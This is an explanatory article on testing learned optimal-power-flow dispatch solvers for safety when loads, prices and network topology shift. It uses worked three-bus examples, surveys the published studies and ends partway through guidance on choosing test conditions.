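# Testing learned power-dispatch solvers for safety when loads, prices and network topology change

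## Power dispatch, learned solvers and distribution shift

Power dispatch is the decision of how much electricity each generator on a grid produces at a given moment. Grid operators make this decision by solving optimal power flow (OPF), the optimisation problem of finding the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any equipment. The full problem is slow to solve for a large grid, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the solution directly. These learned solvers are much faster than conventional programs, but they can return a dispatch that overloads a line or pushes a voltage out of bounds, especially when loads, prices or the grid itself differ from the training data. Safety testing means finding the conditions that cause these failures before an operator encounters them.

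### What the operator decides

The dispatch is the set of output levels the operator orders from the generators. In models that include voltage, it also contains the voltage each generator should hold. Two large US operators, MISO in the central states and PJM in the east, compute a new dispatch every five minutes. Chen, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, put the time available for this at well under a minute. PJM (2016) describes a program that starts automatically at each five-minute interval, or whenever the operator runs it, and uses data on which generators are online, what prices they offer and how much load to expect. An earlier step decides which generators will be running. At MISO, the day-ahead market makes 99% of those on-off decisions.

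The goal is to find the cheapest feasible dispatch, meaning the cheapest one that meets demand and keeps every generator, voltage and line within its limit. Suppose a town needs 100 MW. A nearby generator charges $50 per megawatt-hour and a distant one charges $20, but the only line from the distant one can carry at most 60 MW. The cheapest feasible dispatch takes 60 MW from the distant generator and 40 MW from the nearby one. The line limit is called binding because this dispatch sits exactly on it. The French transmission grid, which Chen and colleagues use for their experiments, has 8,965 lines and transformers and 1,890 generators, and nobody can tell in advance which limits will bind.

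### The AC and DC forms of the problem

Carpentier first formulated OPF in 1962, according to FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, a series of studies from the US energy regulator. The full version, AC-OPF, uses the nonlinear equations of alternating current. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a benchmark of learned solvers, write it essentially like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
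\min_{P_g,\,Q_g,\,V,\,\theta}\quad & \sum_{i} C_i(P_{g,i}) && \text{(cost)}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}) && \text{(active power balance)}\\
& Q_{g,i}-Q_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}) && \text{(reactive power balance)}\\
& P_{g,i}^{\min}\le P_{g,i}\le P_{g,i}^{\max},\quad Q_{g,i}^{\min}\le Q_{g,i}\le Q_{g,i}^{\max} && \text{(generator limits)}\\
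& V_i^{\min}\le V_i\le V_i^{\max} && \text{(voltage limits)}\\
& P_{ij}^2+Q_{ij}^2\le (S_{ij}^{\max})^2 && \text{(line limits)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The index *i* runs over the buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. *P* is active power, which does useful work, and *Q* is reactive power, which oscillates between equipment and grid and mainly affects voltage. The subscript *g* marks generation and *d* demand. *C* is the cost of a generator's output, a quadratic function of its active power. *V* is the voltage magnitude at a bus and θ is its phase angle. θ with two indices is the difference in phase angle between two buses. *G* and *B* describe the electrical properties of the lines. Topology, meaning which lines, transformers and generators are connected and how, enters the problem through *G*, *B* and the generator limits. Liu and colleagues also cap the angle difference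 across each line and set one angle to zero as a reference.

The products of voltages with sines and cosines make this problem nonconvex, so a program can stop at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood. DC-OPF removes them. It fixes every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, assumes small angle differences and ignores line resistance, and with it the losses. What remains is short enough for one line, here close to the form in Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*:

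$$
\min_{p}\; c(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum p=\sum d,\qquad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\qquad -\bar f\le S(p-d)\le \bar f
$$

In this form, *p* and *d* are the generation and demand at every bus, *f* with a bar over it gives the line limits, and the matrix *S* gives the flow on each line caused by injecting one megawatt at each bus. A line outage changes *S*, and a generator outage sets that generator's limits to zero.

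Operators often use the DC form because they can count on solving it in time. Fifty years after Carpentier, FERC still knew of no fast, robust method for the AC problem, and thought a good one might save tens of billions of dollars a year. MISO's five-minute program is a linear program built on the DC equations, with an estimate of losses added. It can violate power balance and line limits in exchange for a large penalty, so a tester can't assume that the conventional answer never breaks a limit. More generally, DC-OPF contains no voltages, so a dispatch that satisfies it can still break a voltage limit. *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (Pandey, Almassalkhi and Chevalier, 2023) describes how US operators pair their scheduling program with a separate security analysis, which checks the result against the AC equations under outages.

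Security-constrained OPF adds the line limits for every outage on a chosen list, so the dispatch stays within limits after any one of them. These outages are usually N-1 cases, in which exactly one line, transformer or generator is out of service. Chehade and Zhu describe security-constrained OPF as more common in grid operation than plain OPF.

### Power flow calculations

A power flow calculation takes a dispatch as given and solves the network equations for the resulting voltages and line flows, without optimising anything. In the AC version that Liu and colleagues use, the inputs are the active output of every generator except one, the slack generator, and the voltage magnitude at every generator. An iterative method (Newton-Raphson) finds the rest. Total supply must equal demand plus losses, but the losses are unknown until the flows have been calculated, so the slack generator's output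 is left free to make up the difference and can end up beyond its limit.

This makes a power flow calculation the natural check on a dispatch from any source. Some trained models, called power flow surrogates, imitate this calculation. They predict voltages and flows for a given dispatch but do not choose the dispatch, so a company that announces "AI for power flow" may not be describing a dispatch solver.

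### How a learned solver is made

Real grid data are hard to get, mainly because regulation restricts sharing them, so most research teams start from a single published snapshot of a grid and generate variations around it. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) document each step for *PGLearn*, a public collection of training data. For every sample, they scale the whole grid's demand by one random factor, between 80% and 120% of the snapshot for a common 118-bus test grid. They then multiply each load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. For N-1 cases, they also switch off one generator or one line, but never a line whose loss would split the network in two.

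A conventional optimisation program, the reference solver, then solves every sample. Klamkin and colleagues set aside the samples for which it finds no solution, shuffle the rest, and use 80% for training and 20% for testing. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its output is close to the reference solver's dispatch. In use, the trained network takes the operator's current conditions and produces a dispatch in a single pass, without iterating.

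Because of the shuffle, test samples come from the same distribution as the training samples, so a good test score is evidence about that distribution only. Discarding the infeasible samples also means the model has no training example of a situation in which no feasible dispatch exists, yet it will still return a dispatch when given such a situation.

Liu and colleagues sort learned solvers into three families by how they deal with limits. One family, plain regression, relies only on imitating a reference solver. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted dispatch and the reference solver's. The model can be a linear formula, an ordinary neural network or a graph neural network, whose layers pass information between neighbouring buses. Training penalises an error that overloads a line no more than an equal error that does not. It is also unclear how much the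 neural network adds, since Dada (2025) found in *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* that simple linear baselines can perform comparably to neural models on the AC problem.

Models in the penalty family have an extra term in the training loss:

$$
\text{loss}=\text{imitation error}+\lambda\times\text{size of the limit violations}
$$

The weight λ may stay fixed, or the training procedure may raise it for limits that the model keeps breaking. Another variant penalises departures from the mathematical conditions that an optimal dispatch must satisfy. Some methods replace the imitation error with generation cost and keep the penalties, so the training samples don't have to be solved first. Penalties make violations rarer on the training samples. They cannot strictly enforce a limit, as Chehade and Zhu point out, because they act only during training, and nothing in the model compares the dispatch with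 the limits once it is in use.

Hybrid solvers add a step that enforces operating limits. One kind solves a small optimisation problem to move the predicted dispatch to the nearest point that satisfies the DC limits. Another runs a power flow calculation, fixes any generator that has exceeded its reactive power limit at that limit, and runs the calculation again. A third uses the model only to predict which limits will bind and leaves the dispatch to a linear program. The correction takes time, and Chehade and Zhu warn that moving a prediction back inside all the limits can be about as hard as solving OPF itself. Their design builds the neural network out of the iterations of a conventional algorithm, with the line data as an input at every step. For DC-OPF, its output is optimal and feasible if the iterations converge, so training affects only how quickly they converge.

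### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. Conditions drawn from the same range and pattern as the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. Klamkin and colleagues note that most earlier studies vary each load independently. The increases and decreases then largely cancel out, so total demand hardly changes from one sample to the next. A hot evening when every load rises together is out-of-distribution for a model trained on such data, even if each load stays within its training range.

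Distribution shift takes two forms here. In one, the inputs change, as when demand rises above anything in the training data, a fuel price doubles, or a combination of running generators appears that no sample contained. New generator combinations are routine. Chen and colleagues replicated MISO's process on the French grid for all of 2018 and counted 5,380 different combinations in 8,760 hours. To handle this, they train new models every day. Once the next day's on-off decisions are known, they sample scenarios around the forecasts and train separate models before midnight, each covering one or a few hours of that day.

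In the other form, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. Suppose the town's learned solver receives only the load as input, and damage to the line cuts its limit from 60 MW to 50 MW. The load is still 100 MW, so the solver still returns 60 MW and 40 MW, and the line carries 20% more than its new limit. This is a hidden change, meaning a change in the problem that the solver's inputs don't include.

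A tester first needs the list of a model's inputs, because it determines whether an event shows up as an unusual input or doesn't appear in the inputs at all. Most of the models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark map loads to a dispatch, so their inputs don't include a new fuel price. Chen and colleagues' model takes up to 24,403 numbers, including generators' costs and limits and which units are running, so the same price change appears as an unusual input.

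### Why speed is wanted, and who uses learned solvers

An operator that dispatches every five minutes with a DC program already gets its answer in time, so the argument for speed is mostly about the other calculations it would like to run. Because wind and solar output is uncertain, the operator wants to know the best dispatch under many possible futures, but solving OPF for each takes too long. In POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that the plausible scenarios can run into the billions while operators analyse only a few. Neural networks can be up to 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver, but their answers may violate the grid's limits (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022). Faster solvers might also let operators replace the DC approximation with the AC equations.

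Prediction errors matter less in scenario analysis than in dispatch. Chen and colleagues say they do not aim to replace the optimisation that clears the market. Their predictions feed into aggregate measures of risk, where a small error in one scenario does little harm. In a live dispatch, the same error would affect the instructions sent to generators and the load on a line.

Little has been published about grid operators' use of learned solvers. The Texas operator's review, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), reports machine learning tools for forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads, and a tool under development for spotting price anomalies. It lists faster security-constrained OPF only as a potential use. ERCOT says the current calculation is so slow that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies. In California, according to the vendor (Khuhro,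 in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*), AI agents in production review requests to take equipment out of service, and staff make the final decision. Colombia's operator helped develop a new framework for five-minute dispatch, described in *An Optimization Based Framework for Real Time Power System Operation* (2026), which uses conventional mixed-integer optimisation on a DC network model. A promotional article in the Los Angeles Times, *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026), reports a utility's trial of a power flow surrogate that makes fast predictions for planning.

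None of these accounts describes a learned solver that sets live dispatch. They do not establish what PJM, MISO, Britain's NESO or the Chinese grid companies are doing in 2026, and an operator could be running an unpublished trial. Still, they are consistent with Pandey and colleagues, who found in 2023 that data-driven tools had flourished mainly in academic research and that many had never been tried on a grid of realistic size.

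Most evidence on how learned solvers fail comes from simulation, and simulated data may be easier to predict than real data. *Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (2025) studies a related problem, reactive power dispatch, on Uruguay's national grid. Prediction errors rose significantly when the researchers replaced synthetic demand and generation data with nearly two years of actual records.

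## How a change in load, price or topology leads to an unsafe dispatch

A three-bus network can show how a learned solver makes no errors on its training conditions and still overloads a line when those conditions change. Power from generator 1, at bus 1, costs $20 per megawatt-hour, and power from generator 2, at bus 2, costs $40. All the load is at bus 3. Three lines, identical except for their limits, join the buses in a triangle. Line 1-3 can carry at most 100 MW and line 2-3 at most 80 MW. Line 1-2 and the two generators are large enough that their upper limits never matter.

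Power from generator 1 reaches the load by two routes. Two-thirds of it takes the direct line, and one-third takes the route through bus 2, which is twice as long. Generator 2's output divides in the same way between line 2-3 and the route through bus 1. In the DC model, with outputs *P*₁ and *P*₂ and load *D*, the dispatch has to satisfy:

$$
P_1+P_2=D,\qquad f_{13}=\tfrac23P_1+\tfrac13P_2\le 100,\qquad f_{23}=\tfrac13P_1+\tfrac23P_2\le 80
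$$

Suppose the training loads run from 100 to 140 MW. Generator 1 can serve all of them alone, since line 1-3 carries only 93 MW even when the load is 140 MW. The correct dispatch in every training sample therefore has generator 1 producing *D* and generator 2 producing nothing, and the solver learns exactly that rule. On new loads from the same range, its feasibility rate is 100% and its cost gap is zero.

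### Load changes and the next binding limit

At a load of 165 MW, the rule gives 165 MW from generator 1 and nothing from generator 2. Line 1-3 then carries 110 MW, 10% more than its limit. The cheapest feasible dispatch is 135 MW from generator 1 and 30 MW from generator 2, which puts the line exactly at its limit.

The rule stops being correct at 150 MW, where generator 1 alone fills line 1-3. Beyond that point, each extra megawatt of load requires two more megawatts from generator 2 and one fewer from generator 1:

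$$
(P_1,P_2)=\begin{cases}(D,\;0) & D\le 150\\ (300-D,\;2D-300) & 150\le D\le 180\end{cases}
$$

The correct dispatch changes direction at 150 MW, without a jump. Generator 1's output rose with load throughout the training samples, but above 150 MW it has to fall as load rises, so extending the training trend worsens the overload with each added megawatt. Above 180 MW, both lines into bus 3 are full and no dispatch is feasible, but the rule still outputs one.

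Any DC-OPF behaves like this. According to *The Optimal Power Flow Operator* (2019), the number of binding limits at the optimum is one fewer than the number of generators. Here, one limit binds. Below 150 MW it is generator 2's minimum output of zero, and above 150 MW it is the limit on line 1-3. As long as the same limits bind, the optimal dispatch is a linear function of load. *PGLib-CO2* (2025) uses the term "critical region" for the set of loads over which this holds.

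In AC-OPF, the pieces of the optimal dispatch are curved, but they still meet at bends. *Optimal Power Flow Based on Physical-Model-Integrated Neural Network with Worth-Learning Data Generation* (Hu and Zhang, 2023) gives a three-bus AC example in which the cheaper generator reaches its maximum output at a load of 3.84 units. A neural network trained on four random samples, none of them near that load, made large errors around the bend. *DeepOPF* (2020) proves that the optimal AC dispatch changes continuously with load wherever the optimum is unique, so in those cases the dispatch can bend as load changes but cannot jump.

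Hu and Zhang point out that the number of pieces of the optimal dispatch function can in theory grow exponentially with the number of limits, which makes it unlikely that random sampling will cover them all. The problem is smaller in practice because only a small proportion of line limits usually bind, even when loads vary a lot, but the number of pieces can still be large compared with the training data. Liu and colleagues counted the combinations of binding limits in their DC training sets and found 3 on a 30-bus grid, 64 on a 118-bus grid and 1,032 on a 300-bus grid. With 10,000 training samples, the 300-bus grid has fewer than ten samples per combination on average, so a shift in load can easily lead to a combination that training barely covered.

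In the three-bus training data, the binding limit was generator 2's minimum, which a solver can respect by replacing any negative output with zero. Past 150 MW, the binding limit is on a line, where the flow depends on both generators. Liu, Wu and Zhu (2022), in *Topology-aware Graph Neural Networks for Learning Feasible and Adaptive AC-OPF Solutions*, say that line and voltage limits are harder to satisfy than generator limits because line flows and voltages depend on the whole system.

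### Price changes

Now suppose the load is 140 MW and generator 1's price rises to $50. The feasible dispatches are those in which generator 1 produces between 40 and 140 MW and generator 2 supplies the rest. The limits don't depend on prices, so the price rise doesn't change this range, but it moves the cheapest dispatch from one end of the range to the other. The correct dispatch is now 40 MW from generator 1 and 100 MW from generator 2, which loads line 2-3 to its limit and costs $6,000 an hour.

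A solver that doesn't receive prices as inputs still returns 140 MW and 0 MW. This dispatch costs $7,000 an hour, 17% more than necessary, but it breaks no limit. If only prices change, a dispatch that was feasible stays feasible.

A solver that does receive prices can fail more dangerously. Suppose its training data also include samples where generator 2 is cheaper, but only at loads up to 120 MW. Generator 2 can serve those loads alone, so the rule "assign the whole load to the cheaper generator" fits every sample. At 140 MW with generator 1 at $50, the rule assigns all 140 MW to generator 2, and line 2-3 carries 93 MW, 17% above its limit. This can happen even if that load and that price each appeared in training, as long as they never appeared together.

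Liu, Wu and Zhu include the cost curves among their model's inputs because generators' offers differ from one OPF problem to the next. The model needs them to keep dispatch costs low. After a price shift, the main risk with a solver that ignores prices is excess cost, but when a solver uses them, a tester also has to check the limits that bind at the new optimum.

A small price change can make the optimal dispatch jump. Suppose each generator has a constant price and the load is 140 MW. As soon as generator 1's price passes $40, the optimum switches from 140 MW on generator 1 and 0 on generator 2 to 40 and 100. A neural network with a continuous output has to pass through dispatches in between, such as 90 and 50. In the DC model, any weighted average of two dispatches that are feasible for the same load and network is also feasible, so these in-between dispatches cost slightly more than the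 optimum but overload nothing. The AC equations are nonlinear and don't guarantee this. With quadratic costs, the optimum moves gradually instead of jumping.

### Outages and hidden changes

Suppose the prices are back at $20 and $40, the load is still 140 MW, and line 1-2 is out of service. Each generator can now reach the load only through its own line, so line 1-3 carries *P*₁ and line 2-3 carries *P*₂. The correct dispatch is 100 MW and 40 MW. The solver still returns 140 MW and 0 MW, so line 1-3 carries 40% more than its limit.

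This is a hidden change, and the load of 140 MW is within the training range, so comparing the input with the training data can't reveal it. The lost line wasn't close to any limit and didn't connect to the load bus, but it gave generator 1 a second route. Without that route, the bend moves from 150 MW to 100 MW, and the solver's rule is wrong for every training load above 100 MW.

A load increase makes the effects of the outage worse. At 165 MW with line 1-2 out, the solver's dispatch overloads line 1-3 by 65%, compared with 10% for the load increase alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of power flow surrogates, also finds that combined topology and load shifts are harder for surrogates than topology shifts alone.

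After some outages, no dispatch can serve the full 140 MW load within the line limits. Losing line 1-3 leaves a single 80 MW line into the load bus, and losing line 2-3 leaves a single 100 MW line. If generator 1 is lost, generator 2 can deliver only 120 MW before line 2-3 reaches its limit. A tester needs the reference solver to distinguish these cases from the outage of line 1-2, where a feasible dispatch exists but the learned solver misses it.

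Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, describe the effect of an outage in general terms as an operator shift. For a fixed topology, with its electrical properties collected in a matrix *Y*, the power flow equations define a function from inputs *x* (loads, generator outputs and voltage settings) to results *y* (mainly the remaining voltages and angles, and the generators' reactive power):

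$$
F(x,y;Y)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y=\mathcal F_{Y}(x)
$$

An outage changes *Y*, and so changes the function that maps inputs to correct outputs, even if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A model trained on the old topology still approximates the old function. In the three-bus network, a power flow surrogate trained before the outage would still predict 93 MW on line 1-3 for the dispatch of 140 and 0 MW, when the true flow is 140 MW. An operator who used that surrogate to check the learned solver would approve the overload.

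Jolotia and Pareek argue that giving the model the new topology as an input doesn't solve the problem. A graph neural network's weights are fitted to the topologies in its training data, so it must still extrapolate when an outage is not in that data. The errors they measured in such models support this argument.

The argument about surrogates applies only in part to dispatch solvers. An outage of a loaded line changes the flows, but it changes the cheapest dispatch only if the old dispatch would now violate a limit. At a load of 90 MW, losing line 1-2 raises the flow on line 1-3 from 60 to 90 MW, but using generator 1 alone is still correct, so the learned solver would be right even though the surrogate would be wrong about the flows. Testing outages mainly at light load will therefore overestimate how well a learned solver handles them.

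### Why training penalties may not help

A penalty for overloading line 1-3 adds this term to the training loss:

$$
\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \tfrac23P_1+\tfrac13P_2-100\right)
$$

On the training loads, the learned rule puts at most 93 MW on the line, so the term is zero in every sample. λ multiplies this term, so raising λ does not change the rule the solver learns.

Training on loads up to 165 MW would make the old rule incur the penalty, so the solver could learn to return 135 MW and 30 MW at the top of the range. But the two fractions in the penalty describe the intact network. When line 1-2 is out, that dispatch puts 135 MW on a line limited to 100 MW, and the penalty is still zero because it is calculated with the old fractions.

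Liu and colleagues found the same weakness on their 118-bus grid. In a test case with heavier loads and different operating limits, the models trained with penalties broke limits about as badly as a plain neural network. They attribute this to the training loss, which encodes the constraints of the training scenario. A penalty can help with new limits only if training includes examples of them and the solver's inputs show which limits apply.

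Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, studied three solvers that incorporate the physics in different ways. None of them revised the dispatch using the violations that a power flow calculation would show.

### Why infeasible answers look cheap

The overloads in the three-bus network come with what look like savings:

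| Case | Cheapest feasible dispatch (MW, cost per hour) | Solver's dispatch (MW, cost per hour) | Cost gap | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load 165 MW | 135 and 30, $3,900 | 165 and 0, $3,300 | −15% | 10% |
| Load 140 MW, generator 1 at $50, prices not an input | 40 and 100, $6,000 | 140 and 0, $7,000 | +17% | None |
| Load 140 MW, generator 1 at $50, prices an input | 40 and 100, $6,000 | 0 and 140, $5,600 | −7% | 17% |
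| Load 140 MW, line 1-2 out | 100 and 40, $3,600 | 140 and 0, $2,800 | −22% | 40% |
| Load 165 MW, line 1-2 out | 100 and 65, $4,600 | 165 and 0, $3,300 | −28% | 65% |

The only safe dispatch in the table is the one that costs more than the optimum. If the reference solver has found the cheapest feasible dispatch, any cheaper one must break a limit or fail to meet demand. A binding limit stops the operator from using more of a cheap generator, so breaking it saves money. With all lines in service, moving 3 MW of production from generator 2 to generator 1 adds 1 MW to line 1-3 and saves $60 an hour. At 165 MW, the learned solver overloads the line by 10 MW, which accounts for the whole $600 difference in hourly cost.

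Small prediction errors have the same effect. The optimum usually lies on the edge of the feasible region, as Hu and Zhang explain, so even a tiny error can put the dispatch outside it. In *Learning Optimal Solutions for Extremely Fast AC Optimal Power Flow*, Zamzam and Baker (2019) therefore train on solutions to a problem with slightly tighter voltage limits, so that predictions with small errors still meet the real ones. The tighter the limits, the more the dispatch costs. A similar margin of a few megawatts on line 1-3 would absorb ordinary prediction errors, but not the 40 MW overload that follows the outage.

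A cost gap close to zero does not show that a dispatch is safe. On Liu and colleagues' 300-bus DC grid, linear regression had an average cost gap of −0.003% and still broke network limits. Production can move between generators with similar prices, which changes the line flows but barely changes the total cost. Voltages can also deteriorate with little change in cost. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) tested trained models on shifted loads and found that the economic cost stayed within about 0.2% of the reference solver's. Nearly all of the models' shortfall came from penalties for voltages outside their limits.

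### What the AC equations add

In the AC problem, a dispatch can also fail because of losses, reactive power or the power flow equations. Learned AC solvers usually leave the slack generator's output to the power flow calculation. Zamzam and Baker criticise an earlier design that also fixed this output, saying that only about half of its answers were feasible for load changes of up to 10%. Leaving the output free avoids that problem, but the other generators' errors then add up in the slack generator's output.

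How severe a failure looks depends on which generator is the slack generator, the one that covers any imbalance in the test. Suppose a different learned solver never orders more than the highest output in its training data, so at a load of 165 MW it assigns 140 MW to generator 1 and 0 to generator 2. The dispatch is 25 MW short, ignoring losses. Line 1-3 is overloaded by under 2% if generator 2 supplies the missing 25 MW, but by 10% if generator 1 does. *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (Anton and Ilić, 2026) describes the single slack generator as a simplification. On a real grid, automatic controls spread an imbalance over many generators, so a test with one slack generator can give inaccurate flows.

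A generator holds the voltage at its bus by producing or absorbing reactive power, which it can do only within a fixed range. When it reaches the end of that range, its reactive output stays at the limit and the voltage drifts. Anton and Ilić recalculate the network's response after each generator reaches its limit, because losing one generator's voltage control changes what the others have to supply. The grid can therefore end up with a voltage outside its limits even when all of a learned solver's voltage setpoints are within them.

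The evidence on how often generators exceed their reactive power limits is mixed. Zamzam and Baker describe these violations as rare in their tests, but Liu and colleagues found that reactive power was the largest violation for every AC method in their data-scaling tests, even with 35,000 training samples and no distribution shift.

Sometimes the power flow calculation finds no answer at all. Hu and Zhang's example shows why. One bus in their network holds its voltage at 1, and a line with a resistance of 0.01 connects it to a load *L*. The voltage at the load is:

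$$
V=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1-0.04L}\right)
$$

Above a load of 25, the expression under the root is negative, so no voltage satisfies the equations and the line can't deliver that much power. Anton and Ilić associate this kind of limit with a singular Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that the Newton-Raphson method has to invert at each step. Newton-Raphson can also fail on a solvable case if it starts from a poor guess, so a failure to converge doesn't prove that the dispatch is impossible. Training data rarely contain such conditions. *Beyond Accuracy*, for instance, keeps its load changes moderate because larger ones could make the calculations that generate the data fail.

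Finally, the AC problem can have several local optima for one load, so the training data may contain different answers for nearly identical inputs, depending on where the reference solver stopped. A neural network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of those answers, which may satisfy neither the equations nor the limits. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DeepOPF-AL*, demonstrate this on a two-bus network, where the trained model follows neither of the two correct curves. They also test a 39-bus grid with two solutions per load, whose costs differ by 30% on average. A standard network trained on an equal mixture of the two returned dispatches that were on average 8.6% cheaper than the reference solutions but left a 27.6% mismatch in reactive load. Pan and colleagues propose giving the network the conventional solver's starting point as an extra input, since load and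 starting point together determine a single answer. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) objects more generally that a network with one output can't represent the AC problem's set of solutions, and that it is usually impossible to list them all.

Local optima also complicate the cost gap. On a 14-bus grid, Afrin and Ardakanian ran the conventional solver from five starting points and kept the cheapest feasible result. A single run's dispatch cost 13% more on average than this best result. After they corrected one learned solver's dispatches to be feasible in every test case, those dispatches cost 4% less on average than the single run's. In AC tests, a negative cost gap can therefore mean that the reference solver stopped at a poor local optimum, but a tester has to check the learned dispatch against the grid's limits to find out.

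### From an overload to redispatch or tripping

If operators notice an overload in time, they can redispatch by ordering new generator outputs. At 165 MW on the intact three-bus network, moving 30 MW from generator 1 to generator 2 removes the overload on line 1-3 and costs $600 an hour, the same amount the solver appeared to save. Automatic generator controls wouldn't make this change, because supply matches demand and the frequency is normal while the line is overloaded. Anton and Ilić explain that these controls respond to frequency, which shows whether total supply matches total demand, and they treat redispatch as a new optimisation.

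Protection equipment can disconnect line 1-3 if the overload is large enough or lasts long enough. All 165 MW would then flow over line 2-3, more than twice its limit, and that line could trip too. A chance failure of line 1-3 would overload line 2-3 just as much under any dispatch at this load, but the solver's dispatch can itself cause the failure by overloading line 1-3.

A disturbance in Europe on 8 January 2021 shows how quickly an overload can spread. ENTSO-E (2021), the association of European transmission operators, traces it to flows that were higher than the grid models had predicted, not to a learned solver. The flows overloaded a busbar coupler, a connection between two sections of a substation, at Ernestinovo in Croatia. Overcurrent protection disconnected the coupler at 14:04:25.9, according to ENTSO-E's *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January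 2021* (2021). Balkan Green Energy News' *Breakdown of Continental Europe Synchronous Area started in Croatia* describes how power then shifted to neighbouring lines and overloaded them. A line in Serbia tripped 22 seconds after the coupler, and others followed. At 14:05:08, about 42 seconds after the coupler disconnected, the continental grid split in two, leaving the north-western part about 6.3 GW short.

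## Choosing the operating conditions to test

A test score is evidence only about conditions like those in the test cases, so the tester first writes down the loads, prices, generator availability and topologies for which the operator intends to use the learned solver. This operating range may cover only a few hours for models like those Chen and colleagues retrain every day, but it needs to cover every season for a solver that stays in use for a year.

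Turning the range into test cases takes five steps:

1. List everything that varies, including things the solver does not receive as inputs.
2. Set a range for each item from operating records and planned outages.
3. Keep items together if they rise and fall together on the real grid.
4. Combine the items, because an outage and a heavy load can cause a failure that neither causes alone.
5. Add cases from beyond the range, and score them separately.

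### What varies, and what happens when a test leaves it out

Popli, Davoodi and colleagues (2024), in *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, named five factors that training and test data should cover: the size and distribution of active loads, their power factors, generator outages, line outages and generation costs. A load's power factor determines how much reactive power it draws with each megawatt. The team surveyed 16 earlier studies of learned models for power flow and OPF and found that they neglected most of these factors. Data collections released since then cover more of them, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest, but the accompanying experiment still gives some idea of what tests can miss when they leave out each factor.

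The experiment used a 60-bus version of the Nordic grid with 22 loads, 22 machines and a tie-line that imports power from Norway. A conventional program solved the AC problem, requiring each dispatch to stay within limits after any one of 52 outages (33 lines and 19 generators). Popli and colleagues produced nine datasets of about 10,000 cases each. They trained a neural network on 80% of one dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% or on the test cases of another dataset. The network took the active and reactive power of every load as input and predicted the active and reactive power of every machine and the tie-line.

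They generated the active loads and power factors like this:

$$
P_D=\big(\alpha P^{\text{high}}+(1-\alpha)P^{\text{low}}\big)(1+\beta_P w_P),\qquad pf=pf^{\,\text{high}}(1+\beta_Q w_Q)
$$

The random number α lies between 0 and 1 and scales all loads together between 60% and 100% of their peak. The *w* terms are normally distributed noise, independent for each load, and the two β values set its strength. In the base dataset, the β values are 0.07 for active power and 0.02 for power factors. In the simplest dataset, both are zero, so all loads scale together and power factors never change.

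The network trained on the simplest dataset, which had proportional loads, scored best of all on its own test cases. Its root-mean-square error in the tie-line flow was 2 MW there, but 113 MW on the base dataset. The network trained on the base dataset also predicted well on the proportional loads. An excellent test score can therefore mean that the test cases were too simple.

The next table shows how the base network did when something other than the load pattern changed. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Popli and colleagues excluded outputs with negative scores from their averages, so the table also shows how many of the 23 outputs each average includes.

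| Test cases | R², active power (outputs counted) | R², reactive power (outputs counted) |
|---|---|---|
| Base dataset | 0.973 (22) | 0.927 (23) |
| Power factors vary more | 0.761 (13) | 0.559 (14) |
| Gas and tie-line costs two to three times higher | 0.760 (13) | 0.625 (13) |
| Line 1043–1044 out | 0.688 (10) | 0.423 (7) |
| Line 1011–1013 out | 0.909 (23) | 0.803 (21) |
| 720 MW generator out | 0.942 (17) | 0.814 (19) |
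| 965 MW generator out | 0.852 (17) | 0.564 (19) |

Both lines are rated at 175 MVA, but losing line 1011–1013 barely affected the predictions, while losing line 1043–1044 left 13 of the 23 active outputs with predictions worse than a constant guess. Popli and colleagues explain the difference by location. Most power in this grid flows from north to south over five large lines. Line 1043–1044 is in the south, fairly close to those five lines, and line 1011–1013 is in the far north, where its loss hardly affects the north-south flow. A tester who picks a few outages by line rating could easily pick only harmless ones.

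These numbers measure distance from the reference dispatch, and the study doesn't count how many dispatches broke a limit. R² also exaggerates errors in a generator whose correct output barely varies, because it divides the squared error by the variance of that output. The network received only loads, so its inputs didn't reflect the changes in costs, lines and generators. A solver given that information might do better. Each of these datasets changes one thing relative to the base, so the experiment doesn't test an outage under new prices.

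### Setting the ranges

The five factors are a minimum. Line limits belong on the list too if the operator adjusts them for temperature, and so does switching inside substations, which can split one bus into two. For each item, the tester needs a record of past values and a note of what else changes at the same time:

| What varies | Where to find its range | What it moves with |
|---|---|---|
| Total load and its split between buses | At least a year of metered load, plus the forecast | Weather, time of day |
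| Power factors | Measured reactive load | Time of day, type of customer |
| Generators running | Unit schedules, outage records | Load, prices |
| Lines, transformers and substation layout | Maintenance plan, switching log, the operator's list of credible outages | Season, load |
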